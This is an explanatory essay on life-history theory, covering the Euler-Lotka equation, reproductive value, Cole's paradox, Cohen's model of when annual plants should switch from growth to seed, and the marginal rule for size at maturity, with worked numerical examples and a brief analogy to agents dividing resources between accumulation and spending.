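# Growth first, reproduction later: what life-history theory says about when competitors stop accumulating and start spending

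## Growth, reproduction and the choice between them

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies the timing of growth, reproduction and death. Much of it concerns how an organism divides a limited supply of energy between building its own body and producing offspring, since energy used for one cannot also go to the other. Biologists ask which division at each age leaves the most descendants in the long run.

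An annual plant has to grow and reproduce between germinating in spring and dying in the autumn frost. Its leaves make sugar, and whatever the plant doesn't need to maintain itself can go into either more leaves or seeds. New leaves let it make more sugar later, but only seeds produce descendants. If the plant put all its surplus into seeds from the first week, it would have only two or three small leaves to supply them and would make very few. If it put everything into leaves, it would die large but without descendants. The best schedule lies between these extremes, and in the simplest models the plant switches abruptly from making only leaves to making only seeds partway through the season.

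Allocation is the division of current production between growth, which gets a share u, and reproduction, which gets the remaining 1 − u. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* traces models with this two-way split to a 1954 paper by the ecologist LaMont Cole. A plant's "choice" of u is shorthand for natural selection. Plants inherit slightly different allocation schedules, and the schedules that leave more descendants become common.

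### Survival, births and the growth rate of a lineage

To compare two schedules, a biologist needs to know survivorship and fecundity at each age. Survivorship, l(x), is the probability that a newborn is still alive at age x, so l(0) = 1. Fecundity, m(x), is the average number of offspring produced by an individual of age x. For sexual species, ecologists usually count only females and their daughters. The hazard, μ, is the chance of dying per unit of time, and it determines how fast survivorship falls. If the hazard is the same at every age, then l(x) = e^(−μx). With a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 90% of a generation is still alive after one year and 37% after ten.

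*Life tables*, a chapter of an online text from the University of Oslo, gives the example of a songbird. One nestling in five survives its first year, 90% of those survive the second, and 60% of the remainder survive the third. The proportion alive at age two, l(2), is therefore 0.18, and l(3) is 0.108. Females first breed at age two, when they average three daughters. At age three they average six, and then they die. A newborn female can therefore expect 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 daughters at age two and 0.108 × 6 = 0.648 at age three. The total, 1.188, is her lifetime reproductive success, written R₀.

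Since each female more than replaces herself, the population grows. But R₀ measures growth per generation, and generations vary in length. The outcome of competition between lineages depends instead on the population growth rate r, the rate at which a lineage with a given schedule of survival and births multiplies. Over one year the lineage grows by the factor λ = e^r.

The link between the schedule and r is the Euler-Lotka equation, and its derivation is short. This year's newborn songbirds are the daughters of birds that hatched two and three years ago. To count them, take each of those earlier broods, multiply by the fraction still alive, and multiply again by the daughters each survivor has. If the population has settled into steady growth, the brood of x years ago was smaller than this year's by the factor λ^x. Dividing everything by the number of this year's newborns leaves

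1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over all ages. In words: take the offspring that a newborn can expect at each age, shrink each batch by the amount the population will have grown by then, and add them up. The population growth rate is the value of r that makes the total exactly one. For the songbird this is 1 = 0.54/λ² + 0.648/λ³. There is usually no way to rearrange the equation to get λ alone, so one solves it by trial or by computer. The answer here is λ ≈ 1.07, or growth of 7% a year, with r about 0.068.

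In most of this literature, fitness means the r that a schedule produces. The reason for preferring r to R₀ is that r also depends on when daughters are born. If the bird had all of its 1.188 expected daughters at age two, λ would be the square root of 1.188, about 1.090. If it had them all at age three, λ would be the cube root, about 1.059. After thirty years the early lineage would have multiplied about thirteenfold and the late one less than sixfold, although females in both had the same average number of daughters. *Evolutionary Entropy Shapes Reproductive Lifespan in Age-Structured Populations* (2026) makes the general point that early and delayed reproduction can give the same lifetime replacement but different growth factors.

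### Why a later offspring counts for less

Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains without mathematics two reasons why a future birth is worth less than a present one. The parent may die first, and in a growing population a later offspring is a smaller share of the whole. An offspring that joins a population of a thousand is a thousandth of the gene pool, but one born ten years later, when the population has doubled, is only half that share.

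Both reasons appear in the Euler-Lotka equation, as l(x) and e^(−rx). Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that a small increase in births at age a raises r in proportion to e^(−ra) l(a). With a constant hazard μ, this product is e^(−(r+μ)a), the same formula an economist uses to discount a future payment, with a discount rate of r + μ. For the songbird, one extra daughter at age three raises r only 56% as much as one extra daughter at age two, because the 0.6 chance of surviving the year is divided by the population's yearly growth factor of 1.07. As a yearly rate, the discount is about 0.58, of which death accounts for 0.51 and population growth for 0.07.

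The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher used the same discounting in 1930 to define reproductive value: the offspring that an individual now aged x can still expect, each discounted for the chance that the parent dies and for the growth of the population before the birth. In symbols,

v(x) = (e^(rx) / l(x)) Σ e^(−ry) l(y) m(y),

with the sum running over ages y from x onwards. A newborn has a value of 1 by construction. For the songbird, the formula gives about 5.4 at age one, 6.4 at age two just before breeding, and 6 at age three. A yearling is worth more than five nestlings because it has already come through the year that kills four out of five. Tannira and Bettencourt also derive an identity that any investor would recognise. At every age, the growth rate of reproductive value plus the current yield (births divided by reproductive value) equals r + μ, just as the capital gain on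 a fairly priced asset plus its dividend equals the interest rate.

No population grows forever, and when its size is constant, the r in this discount rate is zero and only the risk of death remains. Kokko reports a result by Mylius and Diekmann that the right measure of fitness then depends on how crowding acts. If crowding multiplies everyone's expected lifetime reproduction by some factor below one, R₀ is the right measure and reproducing early has no advantage in itself. If crowding acts in other ways, r may still be the right measure, or neither may be.

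In a shrinking population, by contrast, a later birth makes up a larger share of the population than an earlier one. Suppose a bad year halves a population, and an animal that delays its only brood until the year is over has a 60% chance of surviving to breed. On average it leaves 0.6 times as many young as it would by breeding at once, but each is twice as large a share of the remaining population, so waiting gives it a total share 1.2 times as large. *When Stress Predicts a Shrinking Gene Pool, Trading Early Reproduction for Longevity* makes a similar argument for a species that breeds once, at one or two years of age.

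### Cole's puzzle

In a growing or stable population, then, waiting is a disadvantage, yet the songbird waits two years and humans wait far longer. Taylor and Prum, in *Developmental Axioms in Life History Evolution*, trace the question of why some organisms do not reproduce as quickly as possible back to Cole's 1954 paper. The evolutionary biologist George Williams wrote in 1966 that a longer juvenile phase "must always be considered a price paid for some more important development."

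Taylor and Prum use the Euler-Lotka equation to ask what that development has to be like, and several plausible answers fail. A long life is not enough to favor waiting. If fecundity and survival are the same at every age, an organism that starts breeding at age one has all the births of one that starts at age two, plus an extra year's births, however long adults live. Dangerous breeding is not enough either, because an organism that waits will face the same danger eventually, has no offspring in the meantime, and may die before it starts. Growth is also not enough if fecundity rises with age whether or not the organism breeds, because early breeders then grow just as large as late ones.

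Delaying reproduction can be advantageous when the benefit of growth depends on waiting to breed. In one of their models, fecundity rises with age and breeding lowers survival, so it is better to take that risk once broods are large. In another, fecundity stops rising at first breeding, so starting early means small broods for life. As an illustration, suppose every individual has a 0.8 chance of surviving each year, with no upper age limit. In one lineage, fecundity is 0.5 a year whatever the age at first breeding. In the other, it is 0.5 multiplied by the age at first breeding, and then stays at that level.

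| Age at first breeding | λ if fecundity is always 0.5 | λ if fecundity is 0.5 × age at first breeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

If fecundity is fixed, every year of delay in reproducing lowers fitness. If growth ends at maturity, the best age to start reproducing is two, and after that the discount on later offspring exceeds the gain in brood size. Annual plants face the second kind of trade-off, since sugar that goes into a seed can never become a leaf.

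Taylor and Prum conclude from this that the equation gives the best age at maturity only after someone has specified the rules of growth, and those rules themselves evolve. For example, the strength of leg bones limits the size of land mammals, but whales escaped that limit by living in water, which a model fitted to land mammals could not have predicted. Their argument is against claims of universal laws across the tree of life, and it doesn't affect the calculation within a given species. Still, it is a good reason to check first what any life-history model assumes about growth.

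The label "Cole's paradox" usually refers to another result in the same paper. The population of an annual that has m₁ offspring and then dies multiplies by m₁ each year. The population of an immortal perennial that has m₂ offspring every year multiplies by m₂ + 1, because the parent also survives. An annual with eleven offspring therefore multiplies as fast as an immortal perennial with ten a year, which makes it hard to see why so many species survive to breed again.

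Hughes (2017), in *Between semelparity and iteroparity*, credits the resolution largely to the ecologists Charnov and Schaffer, who allowed juveniles and adults to survive at different rates. If a fraction Y of newborns and a fraction P of adults survive the year, the annual needs P/Y extra offspring to keep up with the perennial. If one seedling in fifty and eight adults in ten survive, the annual needs forty extra seeds instead of one.

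Cole did not treat r as a measure of fitness. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, shows that Cole thought selection favoured groups that kept a steady, efficient size, and that he considered reproducing at the maximum rate wasteful. Later biologists kept his mathematics but dropped his idea of group selection.

### Breeding once or repeatedly, and growing on or stopping

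Cole's comparison rests on the distinction between semelparity (breeding once and then dying) and iteroparity (breeding repeatedly). Annual plants and some salmon are semelparous; most mammals are iteroparous. Semelparous species can be long-lived, since a plant can grow for many years, flower once and die. Hughes argues that the two categories are the ends of a continuum, and that species differ in how far they concentrate reproduction in time. In his survey of flowering plants, he found many that can shift between the two modes.

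Whether growth ends at maturity is separate from whether an organism breeds once or repeatedly. Humans, for example, stop growing but breed repeatedly. With determinate growth, u falls to zero when reproduction starts and stays there. With indeterminate growth, the organism keeps putting part of its production into its own body after it begins to breed. Taylor and Prum note that insects that go through metamorphosis do not grow as adults, whereas those whose young closely resemble the adults, such as silverfish, can keep growing after maturity.

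### Agents that want things for their own sake

An agent with ends of its own also has to divide what it earns between accumulating resources and spending them on its terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake. Resources it spends no longer add to its growth or defence. A family accumulates when it puts its savings into more farmland, and spends when it pays for music lessons purely because it loves music. On the face of it, farmland corresponds to leaves and music to seeds, and the hazard μ becomes the chance per unit of time of dying or losing the accumulated resources.

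The comparison has some formal support. Tannira and Bettencourt show that replacing body mass with capital turns the condition for the best mix of growth and reproduction into the standard economic rule for the best mix of saving and consumption. But the quantities in the shared equation can have different origins. An organism's discount rate follows from births and deaths, whereas in the economic model it is a preference that the economist assumes. Seeds also grow into plants that make more seeds, while resources an agent has spent, by definition, do nothing further for its growth. It therefore has to be shown that accumulating and spending resemble growing and reproducing, and this may be true for some kinds of agent but not others.

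## The single switch in a season of known length

The allocation problem is easiest to solve for an annual plant, because its season ends on a fixed date. In *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, Cohen (1971) showed that such a plant should switch abruptly from growing leaves to making seed, and derived the day on which it should do so. Many later models of flowering time build on his, and its core takes only a little calculus.

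### Growing first, then making seed

Let x be the weight of the plant's vegetative part, meaning its leaves, stems and roots. (In the previous section x was an age.) Each gram of it produces R grams of new material a day. The season runs from day 0 to the deadline, day T. The plant puts a share u of its production into growth and the rest into seeds, whose weight is S:

dx/dt = uRx

dS/dt = (1 − u)Rx

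Both lines contain the plant's total production, Rx. The best schedule gives the largest S on day T. Later seeds need no discount here, because every seed waits for the same spring, whichever day it ripened.

Suppose for now that the plant may switch only once, on day s. Until then it grows exponentially from its starting weight x₀ and reaches x₀e^(Rs). After that its weight stays the same, and it makes R times that weight in seed on each of the remaining T − s days. Its yield is therefore

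S = x₀e^(Rs) × R(T − s).

If the plant waits one more day, it makes more seed per day but has one day fewer in which to make it. Take R = 0.1, so that the plant grows by about 10% a day. With twenty days left, another day of growth costs a twentieth of the seed-making time, or 5%, and waiting is worthwhile. With five days left it costs a fifth, and the plant should have switched already. Gain and loss balance when 1/(T − s) equals R, so the best day to switch is

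s = T − 1/R.

The quantity 1/R is the time a plant needs to produce its own weight, ten days in this example. In a season of 100 days the plant should therefore switch on day 90. If it weighed one gram at the start, it weighs about 8,103 grams by then, and in the last ten days it makes the same weight of seed. (No real annual grows at 10% a day for three months, a problem that comes up again below.)

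| Schedule (R = 0.1 a day, T = 100, x₀ = 1) | Final weight of seed |
|---|---|
| Switch on day 80 | 5,962 |
| Switch on day 85 | 7,372 |
| Switch on day 90 | 8,103 |
| Switch on day 95 | 6,680 |
| Growth until day 85, even split until day 95, then seed | 7,240 |
| 89% to growth all season | 906 |
| Even split all season | 147 |

A plant that switches five days late produces about 18% less seed than one that switches at the best time, while one that switches five days early produces only 9% less. Dividing production between growth and seed in a fixed ratio all season is far worse. Even the best ratio, with about 89% going to growth, yields only a ninth as much seed as the well-timed switch. An even split yields less than a fiftieth as much, because the plant grows at half speed and never becomes large.

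The starting weight x₀ does not appear in the formula for s, so a seedling that begins at half the size should switch on the same day, though it ends up with half the seed. A longer season delays the switch but doesn't lengthen the seed-making phase. In a 110-day season, the plant would switch on day 100 and produce 2.7 times as much seed.

### Why no mixture does better

So far we have assumed that the plant switches only once. To show that a single switch is the best possible schedule, we have to compare it with every way of varying u from day to day, and each day's u affects production on every later day. The standard tool for such problems is the maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his co-workers developed in the 1950s. Lenhart and Workman's *Optimal Control Applied to Biological Models* (2007) uses a version of Cohen's plant as its opening example.

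The principle replaces one choice about the whole season with a separate choice at each moment. It does this by attaching a price to the thing that accumulates, here vegetative weight. The price is the shadow value, w(t): the extra seed the plant will have at the deadline if it has one more gram of leaf now and acts optimally from then on. A gram of seed always has a price of 1. At each moment, the best u is the one that creates the most value at current prices. Mathematicians call this rate of value creation the Hamiltonian, and for the plant it is

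H = w × uRx + 1 × (1 − u)Rx = Rx[1 + u(w − 1)].

In this expression u appears only once, multiplied by w − 1, so H plotted against u is a straight line and is highest at one of its ends. If a gram of leaf is worth more than a gram of seed, H rises with u and the best choice is u = 1. If it is worth less, H falls with u and the best choice is u = 0. An intermediate share can be optimal only while a gram of each is worth exactly the same, since every value of u is then equally good. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (2022) applies the same argument to a more elaborate plant.

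The shadow value w is easiest to find by working backwards from the deadline. On day T a leaf has no time left to produce anything, so w = 0. Shortly before that, seed is worth more than leaf, so the plant makes only seed. Each gram of leaf then adds R grams of seed on each remaining day, so w = R(T − t). In the example, a gram of leaf is worth half a gram of seed with five days left. Further back, w reaches 1, again on day T − 1/R. Before that day, the plant uses what a leaf produces to make more leaves, so w rises exponentially going back in time. In the example, a gram of leaf is worth 55 grams of seed on day 50 and 8,103 on day 0.

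In this model, when the shadow value of leaf, w, equals 1, a gram of material is worth the same as leaf or as seed. At that point w is falling at a rate of R per day however the plant uses its production, so it cannot stay at 1. It therefore passes through 1 only once, on the way down, and the plant switches exactly once.

Lenhart and Workman caution that the best schedule must satisfy these conditions, but a schedule that satisfies them need not be the best. For Cohen's plant, a short calculation shows that any schedule that satisfies them is the best. The plant's total value on any day is S + wx, the weight of its seeds plus the shadow value of its leaves. New leaves and seeds add to this total, while the fall in w as the deadline approaches reduces it. If the plant always makes whichever product is worth more, the gain and loss cancel and the total stays constant. If it ever makes the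 less valuable product, the total falls. At the deadline leaves are worth nothing, so the total is just the weight of the seeds. No schedule can therefore produce more seed than the seedling was worth on day 0, which is 8,103 grams. With the even split, the total falls steadily from 8,103 to 147.

### Recycled leaves and lost leaves

Cohen's own formula is slightly longer, because he counted only leaves as productive and let the plant reuse some of them. Let L be the fraction of the vegetative body that consists of leaves, R the daily production per gram of leaf, and k the fraction of leaf weight that the plant turns into seed at the end of the season. (Cohen's symbol for this fraction is r.) The plant should then switch on day

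s = T + k/R − 1/(RL).

After the switch, each gram of vegetative tissue produces RL grams of seed a day, and the plant recovers kL grams from it at the end of the season, where L is the fraction of the body that is leaf and k is the fraction of leaf weight recovered. The plant should switch when the seed a gram would produce over the remaining days, plus the weight recovered from it, adds up to one gram. If half the body is leaf, growth is half as fast as before and the switch moves from day 90 to day 80. If the plant can also recover 30% of its leaf weight, the switch moves later, to day 83, because each gram of new growth then yields more by the end of the season.

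Plants also lose tissue to animals, disease and weather, and *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition* extends Cohen's model to such losses. Their effect on timing depends on what the plant loses. If leaves disappear at a constant rate μ while seeds are safe, a gram of leaf produces less and less as the season goes on, and the seed-making phase has to last (1/μ) ln(R/(R − μ)) days instead of 1/R. With a loss of 2% a day, the plant in the example should start making seeds about 11.2 days before the deadline instead of 10. Johansson and Bolmgren (2019) note in *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* that the best date does not change if seeds disappear at the same rate as leaves. The losses then reduce the value of leaf and seed in the same proportion.

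### Workers first, queens later

In 1976 Macevicz and Oster applied this reasoning to social insects whose colonies live for one season, such as bumblebees and many wasps. A single queen founds each colony in spring. Her first offspring are workers, which gather food and raise more young but do not found colonies themselves. Later the colony raises males and new queens, and only the new queens survive the winter. Workers correspond to leaves, and males and new queens correspond to seeds.

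*Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) restates the model. Each worker can provision a fixed number of eggs a day, workers die at a constant rate, and the colony decides how many of the eggs become workers. For a season of known length, the best schedule is again to produce only workers and then switch once to producing only males and queens. The date of the switch depends on the length of the season, the productivity of workers and their death rate. According to *Optimal time-energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same model, the colony should switch roughly one generation before the season ends.

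The 2007 paper also has figures for a sweat bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, near Würzburg in Germany. The colony forages for about 50 days a season, and a worker has a 95% chance of surviving each day and raises about 0.15 offspring a day. The formula for lost leaves applies unchanged because workers die and young queens are assumed not to. It puts the switch about eight days before the end of the season. An average worker needs that long to raise one more offspring, allowing for the chance that she dies first.

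The thesis uses the model to explain why two wasps, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*, switch suddenly from producing workers to producing queens. Many other wasps and bees, including the sweat bee, switch gradually. The insect evidence therefore fits the prediction that workers come before queens better than it fits the prediction that the switch is sudden.

For annual plants, Vincent and Pulliam arrived at the same all-or-nothing schedule in 1980, assuming proportional returns and a constant death rate.

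### When growth slows with size

Real plants do not keep growing at 10% a day. Upper leaves shade lower ones, a taller plant needs more stem, and neighbours use up nearby nutrients. In *Constrained growth flips the direction of optimal phenological responses among annual plants*, Lindh, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked what happens to the switch when production is a function F(x) that rises less and less steeply as the plant gets heavier. They compared exponential growth with two such functions. In the first, the logistic curve, growth per gram falls in a straight line to zero at a maximum weight. In the second, the plant's intake rises with the ¾ power of its weight, while its maintenance needs rise in direct proportion to its weight.

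They proved that an abrupt switch is still optimal, with or without a constant death rate, even though returns to size are now diminishing. On any given day, the plant's size is already fixed, and so is its production. Each gram of that production becomes either a gram of leaf or a gram of seed, however much the plant has already put into either, so H is still linear in u.

The switch date changes because the value of a gram of leaf now depends on how much it adds to production, F′(x), which is less than the plant's average production per gram. The plant should switch when F′(x)(T − s) = 1. In the logistic case, with maximum growth rate P and maximum weight K, F′(x) is P(1 − 2x/K), which falls to zero at half the maximum weight. A logistic plant should therefore flower before it is half grown, however long the season.

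Lindh and colleagues' main result is about how the best flowering date changes with productivity, which may rise with temperature, light or carbon dioxide. If growth is exponential, a more productive plant should always flower later, because 1/R is shorter. If growth slows with size, the best date moves later at first and then earlier as productivity rises. The table shows both cases for a 100-day season and a plant that starts at one gram, with a maximum of 1,000 grams in the logistic case.

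| Maximum growth rate per day | Best day to switch, exponential growth | Best day to switch, logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67 | 66 |
| 0.06 | 83 | 79 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 95 | 34 |

At low productivity the plant never gets near its maximum weight, so the two columns are almost the same. At high productivity the logistic plant is close to half its maximum after a month. More growth would then add almost nothing to its daily production, so it does better to make seed for two months. It is still heavier when it flowers than a less productive plant.

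Plants in good light and moist soil should flower late, and plants in dark places early, a prediction that Iwasa (2023) describes in *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* as close to the observed growth of annual plants. In Lindh and colleagues' model, this prediction holds only while the plants are well below the size at which growth slows.

A longer season can make the best flowering date later or earlier. If only the end of the season moves later, the plant should flower later, whether or not size limits its growth. If the season starts a day earlier and ends a day later, the best calendar date for flowering moves one day later for a plant growing exponentially at 0.1 a day, but about 0.7 days earlier for the logistic plant in the table. The logistic plant's date moves earlier because a plant that germinates a day sooner also approaches its size limit almost a day sooner.

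Lindh and colleagues suggest that this may explain an experiment by Cleland and colleagues, in which extra carbon dioxide made annual wildflowers bloom earlier and grasses later, if the wildflowers were nearer to their size limits than the grasses. But they point out that carbon dioxide may also lengthen the season by saving water, in which case both groups should have flowered later and only the grasses responded optimally. Because the model can explain either response, the experiment gives it little support until someone measures how strongly size limited each group's growth.

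Lindh and colleagues regard the abrupt switch as an approximation. Some annuals, such as the lupin *Lupinus nanus*, switch fairly quickly, but gradual transitions appear to be more common. They also cite a 1983 test by King and Roughgarden, in which the predicted date of the sudden switch closely matched the timing of a gradual transition. This can happen partly because a short transition reduces seed output only slightly. If the plant in the first table split its production evenly from day 88 to day 92, it would lose only 2% of its seed, and selection against such a small loss may be weak. With a ten-day transition it would lose 11%, which is harder to dismiss.

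### What the result depends on

The switch is abrupt only if returns are proportional, meaning that twice as much material for seeds on a given day makes twice as much seed. The thesis on insect colonies found that if returns diminish instead, it can be best to produce workers and reproductives at the same time. Returns also diminish for a plant whose flowers can absorb only so much sugar a day. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* concludes that models with only the direct, linear trade-off always favour a single, complete switch, so a graded schedule in nature indicates some further cost or limit.

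In Cohen's model, the plant's growth also doesn't depend on when its neighbours switch. A plant that stops growing while its neighbours continue may end up in their shade, and its best switching date then depends on theirs.

Above all, the plant has to switch according to how much time is left, but it can observe only the weeks that have passed. Johansson and Bolmgren give a general rule for a growth rate that changes over the season, which is that the plant should switch when the daily growth rates from then until the deadline add up to 1. If growth in the example slowed to 5% a day for the last twenty days, the plant would have to switch on day 80 instead of day 90.

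Many plants time their flowering by accumulated warmth. Johansson and Bolmgren found that this works as well as knowing the future if the season's total warmth is the same every year, however it is spread over the season, because the amount already past then reveals the amount still to come. If the total varies, the rule makes plants flower earlier in warm years, when they should flower slightly later. Suppose a warm year raises the growth rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.125. The best flowering date moves from day 90 to day 92, but a plant that waits for its usual amount of warmth flowers on day 72 and makes less than a third of the possible seed. A plant that uses day length, and so flowers on day 90 every year, loses only about 3% of the possible seed. Johansson and Bolmgren therefore expect day length to be the better cue where total warmth varies but the season's start and end do not.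 If the length of the season is random, an abrupt switch may no longer be best. Cohen found a gradual transition in that case, but Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that an abrupt switch was still best for plants that maximise their average yield.

The deadline can be the end of a growing season that the organism survives. *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* uses a model by Iwasa and Cohen in which a perennial plant goes through a similar sequence every year. It lives partly on last year's reserves in spring, then on current photosynthesis, and later switches from growth to a combination of reproduction and storage for the following year.

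Cohen's formula gives a switching date only if the season ends. In a season of 1,000 days, the plant with exponential growth should make leaves for the first 990, and each day added to the season adds a day of growth. If the season never ended, a plant that followed the rule would never make a seed.

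## When to mature if there is no fixed deadline

Most organisms have no fixed date by which they must finish reproducing. A trout or an oak may live for decades more or die tomorrow, and the simplest model gives it a constant hazard of death, μ. Its remaining life expectancy is then 1/μ at every age. With a hazard of 0.05 a year, an animal can expect another twenty years whether it is five or fifty. The annual plant's reason for switching to reproduction, that few days are left, therefore no longer applies. An organism can still do better by stopping its growth at some point, but the reason has to come from how its production depends on its size.

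### The marginal rule

Let w be body size and P(w) the yearly production of a body of that size, net of maintenance. (The previous section used w for the shadow value of leaf.) A growing organism adds all of P(w) to its body, so dw/dt = P(w). Once it matures, its size stays the same and all of P(w) goes into offspring until it dies.

Suppose the organism has one unit of production to allocate. As offspring, the unit is worth one now. As body, it raises production by P′(w) a year for the rest of the organism's life. Later offspring are discounted at the rate r + μ, so this steady yield is worth P′(w)/(r + μ) in total. The organism should therefore keep growing while P′(w) is greater than r + μ, and mature at the size where

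P′(w) = r + μ.

Kozłowski and Wiegert's *Optimal allocation of energy to growth and reproduction* (1986) gives a slightly different form of the rule, in which growth should continue as long as the gain in production from extra size, multiplied by adult life expectancy, is greater than one. In a stable population with a constant hazard, that life expectancy is 1/μ and the two forms agree. The rule for the seasonal plant whose growth slows with size, F′(x)(T − s) = 1, was almost the same, with the days left in the season in place of life expectancy. The paper covers organisms that breed once, in separate clutches or continuously, and in each case the problem reduces to choosing the age and size at maturity. With high mortality or a short growing season, it is best to mature earlier and at a smaller size.

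The switch is still abrupt, as it was with a deadline, provided that offspring are proportional to the energy that goes into them.

### A worked example

Take P(w) = w^0.75 − 0.1w, where the first term is intake and the second is maintenance. Then P′(w) = 0.75/w^0.25 − 0.1, and setting this equal to r + μ gives

w = [0.75/(0.1 + r + μ)]⁴.

In a stable population (r = 0) with a hazard of 0.05 a year, the best size at maturity is 5⁴ = 625. With a hazard of 0.15 it is 3⁴ = 81, so tripling the hazard cuts adult size to about an eighth. Intake equals maintenance at a size of 10,000, the largest the organism could reach. Even if the hazard is close to zero, the organism should stop growing by a size of about 3,164, where production peaks, because further growth reduces the number of offspring.

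An organism born at size one takes about ten years to reach size 81 and 23.5 years to reach 625. The table shows how many offspring a newborn can expect over its life for various sizes at maturity.

| Size at maturity | Age at maturity (years) | Expected offspring, μ = 0.05 | Expected offspring, μ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 10.1 | 229 | 27.9 |
| 256 | 16.2 | 341 | 22.5 |
| 625 | 23.5 | 386 | 12.3 |
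| 3,164 | 51.2 | 163 | 0.3 |

These numbers are much too high for a stable population, where each newborn leaves one successor on average. In the 0.05 case, 385 of every 386 newborns must therefore die before they start to grow. Losses this early reduce the offspring from every schedule by the same proportion, so the best size doesn't change. The size that suits one hazard does badly under the other. At a hazard of 0.05, an organism that matures at 81 instead of 625 leaves 41% fewer offspring, and at a hazard of 0.15, one that matures at 625 instead of 81 leaves 56% fewer.

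All of this assumes that maturing does not change the hazard. Tannira and Bettencourt also consider different hazards for juveniles and adults, and in that case only the juvenile hazard favors maturing sooner. Suppose breeding is dangerous and the hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.15 at maturity, whenever that happens. In a stable population, the best size at maturity is still 625. Adult life is now short, but it is equally short for an organism that matures small, so the higher adult hazard is no reason to mature sooner.

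### The same rule for savers and mine owners

Tannira and Bettencourt present the maturity rule as a case of a more general one. Someone who can take a reward now or a larger one later should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and take it when the two are equal. For an organism, the reward is the fecundity it would have if it matured at that moment. Fecundity is proportional to P(w), which grows at the rate P′(w) while the organism puts everything into growth, so the general rule becomes P′(w) = r + μ.

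The simplest example is a reward that grows by the same amount every year. After ten years another year adds 10%, and after twenty years it adds 5%. With a discount rate of 5%, the best time to collect is year twenty, or one divided by the discount rate. The owner of a mine should leave ore in the ground while its price, less the cost of extraction, rises faster than the discount rate, and sell if it rises more slowly. A saver for whom every unit of spending is worth the same should build up capital until the return on a little more of it has fallen to the discount rate plus the rate at which capital wears out. The maintenance cost of 0.1 in the worked example has the same role as wear and tear. It appears in the formula for w with r and μ and, like them, reduces the best size.

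Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to retirement. Wages grow more and more slowly with age while the risk of death rises, and their model predicts that Americans retire between 62 and 67, close to when they actually do. The match depends on a death rate at 65 of about 0.7% a year, but life tables give between 1% and 1.6%. With those rates, the model would predict earlier retirement, so this example shows that the rule can produce sensible dates but is weak evidence that people follow it.

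Because the choice of when to stop waiting depends on comparing two rates, an observer can't infer motives or dangers from timing alone. An organism or person who stops early may face a high hazard, or may have rewards that have stopped growing. The evidence on fish below is ambiguous in the same way.

### When no date is best

Under the rule so far, the gain from growth falls as the organism gets larger, until it equals the discount rate. If growth doesn't slow, the two may never be equal.

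Suppose that a body grows at a constant rate g, so that a newborn of size one has reached size e^(gt) at age t. At that age, if it is still alive, it converts its whole body into offspring and dies, as a salmon does. Let k be the number of offspring that a newborn-sized body would yield. A body of size e^(gt) then yields ke^(gt), and the chance of living long enough to produce them is e^(−μt). With a single age of reproduction, the Euler-Lotka equation has only one term:

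1 = e^(−rt) × e^(−μt) × ke^(gt).

Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r = g − μ + ln(k)/t.

The age t appears only in the last term. If k is less than one, conversion is wasteful and ln(k) is negative. The organism takes this loss once per generation, and a longer generation spreads it over more years of growth, so every delay raises r. If k is greater than one, conversion is a gain, and the lineage grows faster the more often it converts, so the best age is as early as possible.

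| Age at conversion (years) | r if k = 0.5 | r if k = 1 | r if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.087 |

The table uses g = 0.10 and μ = 0.02. With k = 0.5, r rises towards 0.08 as maturity comes later but never reaches it, so for any age of maturity, a later one is better. But a lineage that waited forever would have no descendants, so the model has no best schedule in this case.

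A higher hazard lowers r by the same amount for every t, so it does not change the comparison between early and late conversion. In a stable population the hazard does matter, because the lineage gains from waiting only if g is greater than μ, but the best choice is still to convert either at once or never. A body that grows at 10% a year should never convert under a hazard of 2% and should convert at once under a hazard of 12%. Tannira and Bettencourt reach the same conclusion for rewards in general. If the growth rate and the discount rate are both constant, there is no optimal waiting time, and an agent that begins by waiting waits forever. The same applies to debts, where postponing payment always looks better if the debt always grows more slowly than the debtor discounts the future.

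The best date to mature is therefore finite only if something changes during growth. Growth may slow, as in the worked example, where each unit of body adds less to production than the one before, or the hazard may rise. Suppose a body grows at a steady 10% a year in a stable population, while its hazard starts at 0.01 and doubles every ten years. The best age to convert is 33 years, when the hazard reaches 0.10 and matches the growth rate. A deadline is an extreme version of a rising hazard, since the chance of dying is zero until day T and certain on that day. If larger bodies are safer, the hazard falls during growth, which is a further reason to keep growing.

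Suppose an agent gathers resources in order to spend them later. In the basic theory, if its stock grows by a steady percentage, it faces a steady risk of losing everything, and it values each unit of spending equally, its best policy is either to spend everything immediately or never to spend.

### Why fewer deaths may not mean later maturity

The rule seems to predict that prey should mature later and larger if predators disappear, but this prediction needs a further condition because the population growth rate r may change when the mortality rate μ does.

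The animal in the worked example lives in a stable population where predators impose a hazard of 0.15. It matures at size 81, and one newborn in 28 survives to start growing. If enough predators are removed to bring the hazard down to 0.05, the population begins to grow at exactly 0.10 a year. The Euler-Lotka equation contains the population growth rate r and the hazard μ only as a sum, so if the hazard falls by 0.10 at every age, r has to rise by 0.10. Tannira and Bettencourt prove that this holds for any life history. The discount rate r + μ is still 0.15, so the best size is still 81, even though the animals now live three times as long on average.

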